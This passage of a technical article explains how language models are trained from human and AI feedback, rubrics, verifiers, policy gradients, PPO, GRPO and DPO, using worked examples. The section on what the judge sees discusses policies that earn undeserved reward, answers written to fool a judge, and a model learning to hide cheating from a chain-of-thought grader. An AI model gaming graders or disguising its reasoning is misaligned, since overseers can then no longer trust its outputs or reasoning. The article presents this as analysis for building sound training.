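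3. The researchers read off the probabilities that the feedback model gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as its next words, and rescaled them to add up to one.
4. A reward model learned to predict these probabilities.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

Suppose the feedback model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.6 and "(B)" 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, and the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 points higher than B. A human rater who only picked A would not have recorded any doubt. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the winner, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

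Each comparison used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The researchers judged that this made the reward model more robust than using the same principle throughout. They admitted choosing the principles ad hoc and thought a wider group of people should write them in future.

The method removed human labels for harmlessness only. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People also wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the feedback model how to do the task.

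Crowdworkers then talked to pairs of models and chose between their replies. They judged the model trained on AI feedback significantly more harmless than models trained on human feedback, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. But the experiment did not compare human and AI judgment on equal terms. The human feedback on harmlessness came from an earlier project in which workers chose the less harmful answer, which probably favored evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The model trained on human feedback was therefore marked down for evasiveness that its training had probably encouraged.

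Written principles are also easier to change than human labels. If Anthropic had relied on human labels, it would have needed a new round of comparisons to discourage evasive answers. With AI feedback, the researchers could edit a principle and run the labeling again. They did this when longer training made the model too harsh and prone to stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

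### AI feedback against human feedback

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Bai and colleagues had not done. On summarization and helpful dialogue, human evaluators strongly preferred models trained either way to one trained by SFT alone, and they liked the two equally when comparing them directly. On harmless dialogue, the model trained on AI feedback did better.

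The two kinds of rater may disagree on particular answers even when the finished models perform equally well. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to score the preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a public dataset graded by OpenAI's GPT-4. In a noticeable number of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer labeled as worse. The same happened in HelpSteer, which people had graded. When the two judges conflict over a pair, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

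AI judges can also introduce the same bias throughout a dataset. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes judges that prefer their own writing and judges that prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. Collecting more labels from the same judge will not average out an error that it makes every time.

### Judges that write before they choose

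The basic feedback model in *Constitutional AI* gave its choice immediately. A judge model can instead write an assessment before giving a score or a choice. Researchers often call such a judge a generative reward model because it generates text, while an ordinary reward model outputs only a number.

Writing before giving a verdict can help a language model judge, because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A judge that must answer immediately has to do all its checking with very little computation. If it writes first, it can check one claim, record the result and use that result when it checks the next.

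Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of answers, about half of which they had written to be harder than an earlier set. Larger models judged significantly more accurately when asked to think step by step. But the written reasoning usually named the winner, so the probability of the final choice came out close to 0 or 100 percent even in doubtful cases, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. They got better behavior by limiting every probability to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the judge's choice but discarded most of its confidence.

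Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a judge for answers based on documents. In their example, a user asks when the novel *1984* was written. The document gives 1949 as the year it was published, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. The answer seems to match the document but is wrong, because Orwell wrote the book in 1948. For each sentence of an answer, their judge first decides whether the sentence agrees with the documents, then reasons about what this implies, and finally decides whether the sentence is true.

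The reasoning step made the judge slightly better at finding false sentences. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. A judge that only checked agreement with the documents scored 0.324, and one that also reasoned scored 0.338. Both scores are low, but errors are hard to find in this data because the labelers had marked about 87 percent of the answers as correct.

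### Training the judge

Judge models usually learn in the same two steps as the assistants they judge. They first learn to imitate written assessments through SFT. In reinforcement learning, the judge is itself the policy being trained. It writes its own assessments and gets a reward when its final choice matches a recorded label.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to produce the examples for SFT. It compared the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair, quoted the passages that made the difference, and condensed them into a few criteria. The researchers kept the criteria only if a judge using them chose the answer recorded as preferred. A model with 8 billion parameters learned from 3,000 of these examples to write criteria for new pairs. A second model learned from another 3,000 to write a justification based on the criteria and then choose an answer. Together,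 the two models averaged 87.0 percent on three benchmarks. Replacing the second model with an untrained judge lowered the average only to 85.8 percent, so most of the performance did not depend on training the judge.

Reinforcement learning on the final label can make a judge's reasoning worse. Ma and colleagues found that a judge rewarded only for correct final labels did worse than the same judge after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. It beat SFT on both of their measures only when they also rewarded its intermediate decisions about the documents and gave extra weight to false sentences. Without that extra weight, a judge could do well by labeling nearly every sentence true, since most sentences in the data were true.

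In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied judges that list criteria for a pair of answers, decide which answer is better on each criterion, and then pick an overall winner. A label that records only the winner gives no information about the criteria or the separate decisions. Suppose a judge picks answer A because it is longer, and then writes "A is better" under every criterion. If A is also the labeled winner, the judge gets the full reward, and training reinforces this way of judging.

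To prevent this, they trained a second model, called a probe, to compare two answers on a single criterion. The probe receives neither the other criteria nor the judge's overall choice, and its weights stay fixed while the judge learns. The judge gets an additional reward for the share of its decisions on individual criteria that match the probe's. The researchers also used good reference criteria during training. They gave the judge its assessment again along with these criteria, and put more weight on the words that the criteria made more likely. They called the method STEP-GRM. The finished judge works without the probe or the reference criteria.

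They compared the results with written feedback from people on the same answers:

| Training of the judge | Correct overall choice (%) | Match between its criteria and people's (%) | Correct decisions on matching criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then rewarded for the overall choice | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then trained with STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

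Rewarding only the overall choice made the judge better at picking winners but worse at explaining its choices. STEP-GRM improved all three figures. A language model converted the people's comments into reference criteria and decisions and also did the scoring, so the last two columns depend partly on how that model interpreted the comments.

A judge that writes an assessment isn't always more accurate than an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number. On RewardBench, the larger STEP-GRM judge, with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.2 percent, while a Skywork reward model with 27 billion scored 93.8. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can tell good content from attractive style, STEP-GRM scored 75.7 and the Skywork model 67.3. Writing an assessment also takes many tokens for every answer judged, while an ordinary reward model processes the answer once.

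### Rubrics

The criteria in these experiments help a judge choose between two answers. Developers can also use a list of criteria, called a rubric, to score a single answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a rubric from a constitution by its scope. A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric in its most specific form belongs to one. They write the reward as

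r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s is the score of answer y on each of the K criteria and w is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia, and how was it chosen? Use at most 50 words." Answer A names Canberra and calls it a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne, but it gives no date and is 80 words long. Answer B says in one short sentence that Sydney beat its rival Melbourne in 1908.

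| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Canberra as the capital | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dates the choice to 1908 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses at most 50 words | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

The developers can see why A won and can change a weight if they disagree. But B still gets half marks for an answer that names the wrong city.

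In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics written for individual prompts as rewards for reinforcement learning. According to Shan and Shao, this method either adds up the weighted scores, as here, or leaves the weighing to the judge. Shan and Shao also say that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while written criticism is more detailed but hard to turn into a number.

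*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem of answer B by marking some criteria as essential. The reward drops to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If naming Canberra is essential, A keeps its 0.7 and B gets zero.

They also adjusted the scores on criteria where all the answers score about the same. Suppose a model copies out text from an image, and three attempts score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 for accuracy. The scores barely differ between a careful attempt and a careless one, so the system stretches them to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It uses only the upper half of the scale when every attempt passes, and only the lower half when every attempt fails. Without this limit, the best of several failures could earn full marks.

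Yu and colleagues at Huawei tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on three sets of training data, and training with rubrics raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. For each run, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for both methods but shouldn't favor either.

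Each prompt needs its own rubric, and developers usually have language models write them. Yu and colleagues had several leading models propose criteria, then merged these into about three per prompt. They list rubric quality as a limitation of their method, because the models may leave out an important step. Generated rubrics can also be too long. Liu and colleagues examined a dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria. When they deleted some criteria at random and retrained their judge, its accuracy fell by less than half a point.

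A rubric can list mistakes instead of merits. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) collected wrong solutions to problems in coding, mathematics and chemical engineering, and had a language model describe the error in each, which produced about 250 descriptions per subject. Their judge looks for the relevant errors in a new solution and marks it wrong if it finds any. The lists improved the judge's accuracy by up to 11.6 percent. A small model trained with this judge came close to the results of training with known answers, and the method needed less than a fifth as many known answers.

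### Verifiers

A verifier is usually a short program that compares a model's final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. It needs very little compute, less than any other kind of judge, and length and flattery don't affect its verdict. But someone must supply the correct answer or the tests for every prompt, and many questions have no answer that a program can check.

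DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, is the best-known published example. Weir and colleagues describe rewards based on fixed rules as critical to developing early reasoning models of this kind. The rules checked whether an answer was accurate and followed the required syntax. A model might, for example, have to put its result in a box at the end so that a program can find it and check it.

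Verifiers reject some correct answers. If the answer key says 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a program that compares the two as text returns zero. Yu and colleagues reduced such errors with separate checks for different kinds of value, including times, lists, mathematical expressions and points in an image. Tests of code can also reject correct answers, for example by requiring an error message to use wording that the task never specified.

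Verifiers also reward some answers that are wrong or right only by luck. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the verifier rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct derivation. Yu and colleagues rewrote some of their multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. In mathematics, two errors in a derivation may cancel out, and a check of the final answer will miss both. Scoring each step can catch such errors, but it needs a judge that can assess the steps.

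Completions are often too varied for a program to find the answer in them, so Yu and colleagues had a language model extract the value and a program check it. They did not let the language model extract a judgment, such as "yes, the answer describes the man's hat correctly", for the program to confirm. The check would then look mechanical even though the language model had made the decision.

### What the judge sees

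Yu and colleagues gave their judge models as little information as possible. They withheld the correct values from the model that extracted values from the answer, because it might have copied them instead of reading the answer. They also withheld the question's image from both that model and the judge for the remaining criteria, because a judge that had the image might solve the problem itself and give credit for an answer that the policy had never written.

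To test these precautions, the researchers constructed 1,000 faulty answers, 250 of each of four types, and measured how often the system gave them credit they had not earned. The table shows three of the types: answers that contained reasoning but never settled on a result, plausible but wrong answers, and deliberate attempts to fool the judge.

| What the system could see or use | No final answer (%) | Plausible but wrong (%) | Written to fool the judge (%) |
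|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image also visible | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Correct values also visible | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program to check values | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

With 250 answers of each type, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On 1,000 ordinary answers, all four versions were between 94.6 and 95.3 percent accurate, so testing only on ordinary answers would hardly have revealed the differences between them. Those differences matter more in training, because a policy that finds a way to earn undeserved credit will keep earning it.

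Even the standard system gave undeserved credit to many answers that never reached a conclusion. The correct value often appeared somewhere in the reasoning, and the system treated it as the answer. This is a practical reason to separate a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, from the answer. Many developers score only the answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

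The usual argument for hiding the chain of thought from the grader is that doing so removes a direct incentive for the model to disguise its reasoning. Developers read the chain of thought to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it considered cheating. If a grader also read it and penalized suspicious reasoning, the model could earn a higher reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The grader couldn't tell these apart unless it noticed the cheating itself.

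Leaving reasoning out of the reward does not ensure that it is accurate. Chen and colleagues rewarded judges only for their overall choice, and the judges came to write assessments that supported the choice badly. Chen and colleagues then scored the reasoning too, which made sense because they could compare the judge's explanations with a separate check. Scoring the reasoning is riskier for developers who want to use a chain of thought as evidence of misconduct, because the model could learn to write what a grader likes to read.

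### Combining the judges

Developers can use more than one source of reward to train a model. Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI comparisons. Ma and colleagues used their judge to score answers for correctness and a second model to score them for usefulness, since a correct answer can still be unhelpful.

Yu and colleagues decided separately for each criterion whether a program or a judge model would check it. In the data they used to train the judge, a program could check 61 percent of the criteria, and 85 percent of the prompts had at least one such criterion. Fixed rules also set the reward to zero if an answer was too long, repeated itself endlessly or mixed languages. Several leading models, not people, scored the answers used to train the judge, and the judge learned to reproduce their median verdict on each criterion. It matched that verdict 95 percent of the time, compared with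 72 percent before training. These figures measure agreement with the leading models, so any error that most of them share counts as correct.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people checked fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and an automatic process then selected tens of millions more. The human-checked pairs made up a couple of percent of the final collection but accounted for most of the improvement in the reward models.

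## How does a score change a model that was never told what to write?

A score can improve a model without showing it a better answer, because a model that answers the same prompt many times writes some good answers and some bad ones. The methods in this section use scores or comparisons to make the model more likely to write the good ones. They differ in how much of that information they use and in what they do with the answers that scored badly.

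### Keeping the best of several answers

The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes N completions of a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one.

Take the model from the Canberra example, which answers "Canberra" with probability 0.3, "I don't know" with 0.1 and "Sydney" with 0.6, and a reward model that ranks the answers in that order. With four samples, "Sydney" reaches the user only if all four are "Sydney", and the chance of that is 0.6⁴, or 0.13. "Canberra" reaches the user if it comes up at least once, which has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general formula. Let F(y) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly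 lower. If no two answers have the same score, the best of n samples is y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

| Samples | "Canberra" | "I don't know" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.130 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

"I don't know" becomes more common with two samples, because it scores higher whenever the other sample is "Sydney". With sixteen samples, "Canberra" nearly always appears and scores higher still.

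Researchers measure how far such a procedure has moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average this over answers drawn from the new distribution. The result is zero if nothing has changed. Many papers used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-N, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper limit. In the Canberra example, it gives 1.84 for sixteen samples, but the true divergence is 1.18. The formula keeps growing with n, while the true divergence can't exceed 1.20, the value for a model that always says "Canberra". The formula is usually close for long completions, each of which is very improbable.

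Best-of-N takes a lot of computation because the model has to write N completions for every question. It also works only if at least one of those completions is good. If the model wrote "Canberra" once in a thousand attempts, sixteen samples would contain it less than 2 percent of the time.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Developers can avoid repeating this work for every question by training the model on the winning answers. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls this rejection sampling and describes it as filtered supervised learning. The current model writes 10 to 30 or more completions for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers run ordinary SFT on the best. Meta used rejection sampling in training Llama 2 Chat.

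If fine-tuning reproduced the winners of best-of-4 exactly, the model would answer "Canberra" 76 percent of the time in a single attempt. The developers could then repeat the procedure with the improved model, and a second perfect round would give the same distribution as best-of-16 from the original model. Real fine-tuning isn't perfect, but this shows how the effects of repeated selection can accumulate without anyone writing an answer.

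The developers also have to decide which completions to train on. They can keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt, or pool all the completions and keep those with the highest scores overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each, in which the overall top five include two completions for one prompt and none for another. Pooling favors easy prompts. It is also risky with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores for different prompts have no common scale. Keeping the top completion for each prompt avoids comparing scores across prompts, but it selects a completion even when all of them are wrong. In the Canberra example, 13 percent of groups of four contain only "Sydney", so the model would train on "Sydney" in those cases.

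Rejection sampling also wastes information. It discards a near miss and a terrible answer alike, and the size of the winning margin has no effect on training.

### Turning a reward into a change of weights

A policy gradient uses all the completions and the size of their scores. The aim is to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all completions of π(y | x) R(x, y). At first sight there is nothing to differentiate. If R is a test suite, a small change in the model's weights has no effect on the score of a given program. But it does affect how often the model writes that program, and therefore the average. Since the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, the gradient of the average reward is

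∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over the model's own completions, so developers can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled completion, they compute ∇log π, the change to the weights that would most quickly make that completion more probable. SFT would make the same change if somebody had supplied the completion as a demonstration. They then multiply this change by the reward. A large positive reward gives a large step toward the completion, and a negative reward gives a step away from it. The reward sets only the sign and size of a step whose direction comes from the model's own answer.

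Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to language models by treating the whole completion as one action. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token gets the same multiplier, whether or not it contributed to the score.

Raw rewards make poor multipliers because the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model have no natural zero. The three answers about Australia could just as well get 12.0, 10.5 and 9.0. All three multipliers would then be positive, so each update would make the sampled answer more probable, even if it was "Sydney". Over enough samples this does no harm, because "Canberra" gets a larger push each time it comes up and the probabilities must add up to one. With few samples, the model may become more likely to repeat whatever it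 happened to write.

Developers therefore subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward, and use R − b as the multiplier. This difference estimates the advantage, the amount by which an answer beats the model's usual standard. Subtracting b doesn't change the average step, because the steps toward each possible answer, weighted by how often the model gives it, add up to zero. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* with an extreme case: if every completion the model writes gets a reward of 1, the policy shouldn't change at all.

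### One step on three answers

To compare a demonstration with a score numerically, suppose each of the three answers has its own logit, a number z that the softmax function turns into a probability by dividing that answer's e^z by the sum of e^z over all three. This is a simplification, because in a real network the answers share weights and consist of many tokens.

A training step that makes one answer more probable raises that answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other answer's logit in proportion to that other answer's probability. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, "I don't know" 0.1 and "Sydney" 0.6, a supervised training step on "Canberra" therefore changes their logits in the proportions +0.7, −0.1 and −0.6.

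The reward model scored the answers 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 1.5 turns these into +1, 0 and −1. The model's average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.3, which serves as the baseline. The effect of a single step depends on which answer the model happens to write:

| Answer written | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Change to "Canberra" | Change to "I don't know" | Change to "Sydney" |
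|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.3 | +1.3 | +0.91 | −0.13 | −0.78 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.09 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| "Sydney" | 0.6 | −0.7 | +0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.39** | **+0.03** | **−0.42** |

Training on the demonstration lowers the logit of "I don't know" because that wasn't the supplied answer. Training on scores raises it on average, because "I don't know" scores 0 and the model's current average score is −0.3.

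The row for "Sydney" shows that one bad score does little to identify a better answer. The score raises the logit of "Canberra" three times as much as that of "I don't know", but only because the model was already three times as likely to say "Canberra". If "I don't know" had been the more probable of the two, its logit would have risen more.

An answer's logit and its probability can move differently. "Sydney" loses so much probability under either method that "I don't know" gains some of it. With a step one-tenth the size of the one above, the probability of "I don't know" rises from 0.100 to 0.1004 with the demonstration and to 0.1016 with the scores. With further training on the demonstration, it falls toward zero. It eventually falls with the scores too, but because the average reward rises above zero as "Canberra" becomes more common, which makes a score of zero worse than average.

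### Comparing answers within a group

The true average reward is easy to calculate for three answers, but a language model could write too many completions to average them all, so developers estimate the average. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a moving average of all the rewards seen during training, which takes little compute but ignores differences between prompts. They got better results with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples several completions of each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

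Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics, also samples a group of completions for each prompt. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, the advantage of completion i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The same answer can therefore get a positive or negative advantage, depending on the other answers in its group. Suppose "I don't know" always gets a reward of 0, and the model writes it once, "Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. The mean reward is −0.25, and "I don't know" gets an advantage of +0.30. If the other three answers are all "Sydney", it gets +1.73, which is more than the +1.51 that "Canberra" got in the first group. If they are all "Canberra", it gets −1.73.

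Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a tiny difference between answers' scores affect training as much as a large one. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* that some developers now standardize rewards across a whole batch of prompts instead, so that a few very easy or very hard prompts don't dominate. He also describes averaging the loss over tokens differently, which removes a bias related to answer length.

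If all the answers in a group get the same score, none of them beats the average and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. In the Canberra example, about 14 percent of groups of four consist of one answer repeated. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, drop such groups and sample replacements.

GRPO does without the network that an older method uses to estimate the baseline. It can still use a reward model, because its formula accepts a reward from any source. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as a method that doesn't require an estimated reward model, which fits its best-known use, with verifiers for mathematics.

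### PPO

That older method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO treats each token as a separate action. A second network, called the critic, reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. PPO compares this prediction with what follows to calculate an advantage for each token, so training can make some tokens less likely even when the answer is good. But the critic must learn these predictions during training, and it is typically as large as the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a copy of the original model.

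PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of answers. The samples came from the policy as it was when it wrote them, and they become less representative as the weights change. For each token, PPO divides its current probability by its probability at the time of writing and calls the ratio f. It then maximizes

min( f A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and clip keeps the ratio between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20 percent. A token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. GRPO keeps this limit and drops the critic.

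Ahmadian and colleagues argued that language models need few of PPO's components. PPO was developed for robots and games, where the policy starts at random and a bad update can ruin it. After pretraining and SFT, a language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. On summarization and dialogue, with Llama and Pythia models, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. In their PPO runs, the clipping limit affected the loss less than 5 percent of the time. RLOO also beat a version of rejection sampling that fine-tuned on the top answer from each group, so the discarded answers contain useful information.

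Their finding about clipping depends on training with fresh samples. Lambert describes newer systems in which some machines write answers continuously while others update the weights, so training uses slightly outdated answers. This makes it more important to limit the updates in some way. A recent variant from the company MiniMax caps the weight of the affected tokens instead of dropping them from the update, as PPO would.

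### Staying close to the original model

A policy trained only to raise its reward will move as far from its starting point as the score allows. When the score comes from a reward model, this takes the policy into text unlike anything the raters saw, where the scores are least reliable. Ahmadian and colleagues report that training without any restraint makes the model's writing less coherent. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away. Training maximizes

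average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy as it was after SFT, and β sets the price. PPO usually builds the charge into the reward by subtracting β log(π / π_ref) from it, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Either way, an answer loses reward if the new policy gives it a much higher probability than the reference model did.

This objective has an exact solution:

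π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 1, the Canberra example gives 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 and 0.6 × 0.368 = 0.221. Dividing each by their sum, 1.136, gives the probabilities in the table.

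| Penalty | "Canberra" | "I don't know" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| β = 3 | 0.441 | 0.105 | 0.453 |
| β = 1 | 0.718 | 0.088 | 0.194 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.042 | 0.034 |

"I don't know" has a reward of zero, so its factor is always 1, and its probability changes only because the other two probabilities do. With a strong penalty, "Sydney" loses more probability than "Canberra" gains, so "I don't know" rises slightly. It peaks near β = 3, where the average reward reaches zero and so equals its own. As the penalty weakens further, "Canberra" eventually gains more than "Sydney" loses, and "I don't know" falls below its starting point. Small policy-gradient steps produce the same rise and fall.

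Even with a perfect reward, the penalty keeps the policy from always giving the best answer. With β = 1, a model that always said "Canberra" would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.20 for its distance from the reference model, for a total of −0.20. The solution in the table gets a reward of only 0.52, but its penalty is just 0.40, which gives it a higher total of 0.13.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The original scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 with β = 1.5 would give the same policy as the rescaled scores with β = 1. Because the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, it can't raise the probability of an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, however high the reward.

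According to Lambert, developers who train on short mathematics problems with a verifier usually remove the penalty by setting β to zero, because a policy has less room to exploit a verifier than a reward model. Some developers have brought the penalty back to keep training stable in long tasks with many steps, where the samples are often out of date.

### Direct preference optimization

The solution gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned it around to find the reward for which a known policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

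r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up over every possible completion. But Z(x) is the same for all completions of a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy directly into the loss normally used to train a reward model:

−log σ( β log[π(y_chosen) / π_ref(y_chosen)] − β log[π(y_rejected) / π_ref(y_rejected)] )

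Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs preference pairs and a copy of the reference model, but it doesn't need a separate reward model, a critic or any new completions during training.

In DPO, the policy also serves as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. For the β = 1 policy in the table above, this gives 0.87 for "Canberra", −0.13 for "I don't know" and −1.13 for "Sydney", which are the original rewards of +1, 0 and −1, each lowered by 0.13. Rafailov and colleagues prove that expressing rewards this way loses no information that comparisons could have supplied. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Every such family of reward functions has one member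 of this form.

Unlike either kind of step in the earlier example, a DPO step that trains the model to prefer "Canberra" over "Sydney" raises the logit for "Canberra", lowers the logit for "Sydney" by the same amount and leaves the logit for "I don't know" unchanged. The step is large while the implicit reward is higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one, and it shrinks as the gap grows in favor of the preferred one.

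The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so in a model with many possible answers, both can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. If the raters always agree about a pair, the loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, as it does for an ordinary reward model. β then slows the policy's drift from the reference model but does not limit how far it goes.

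Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the method achieves its objective on a task with a known reward. A small model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier measured the tone. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO gave a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the classifier's own scores. On summaries of forum posts, judged by GPT-4, DPO beat human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time and PPO 57 percent. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, and their version of PPO may have been weak. Separate experiments are needed to show whether DPO holds up against training on fresh completions.

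In theory, neither method should have an advantage. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it gives the same result as DPO, if both steps work perfectly and the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that a policy can. They add that a reward model contains no information that wasn't in the preference data, and that sampling from the policy doesn't create any.

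### Is copying also a kind of reward training?

Preference training without a separate reward model may look close to copying, and several papers have tried to remove the distinction between judging and copying by writing SFT as reinforcement learning. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats SFT as the special case in which every completion in a fixed dataset has a reward of +1. But Swamy and colleagues' extreme case shows that a model learns nothing from a reward of 1 for everything when it writes the completions itself. In SFT, the information comes from somebody's choice of text before training began.

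*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as if the model had sampled its own completions and received a reward of 1 for exactly matching the supplied answer and 0 otherwise. For this to equal SFT, the reward must be divided by the model's probability of writing that answer. A demonstration therefore has the same weight in training however rarely the model would have produced it.

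In the Canberra example, a verifier that gives 1 to "Canberra" and 0 to everything else produces an average step of +0.21, −0.03 and −0.18. This is the supervised step of +0.7, −0.1 and −0.6 multiplied by 0.3, the probability of "Canberra". When only one answer is acceptable, the average step from scoring has the same direction as the step from a demonstration and differs only in size. If "Canberra" had a probability of 0.001, the verifier's average step would be a thousandth of the demonstration's. The directions differ once the reward function accepts several answers or gives partial credit, as it did for "I don't know".

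Wu and colleagues consider the division by probability a defect because it gives the most weight to the least probable tokens. They multiply each token's SFT loss by the token's probability, which cancels the division. For the one-token answer "Canberra", the resulting step equals the verifier's average step. On five mathematics benchmarks, the modified loss raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.7 points, against 2.1 for ordinary SFT. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gains were 3.5 points with the modified loss and 2.1 with ordinary SFT. The Qwen model, which gained much more, was already specialized in mathematics. The modified loss is a poor choice for teaching unfamiliar material, because it reduces the weight of tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

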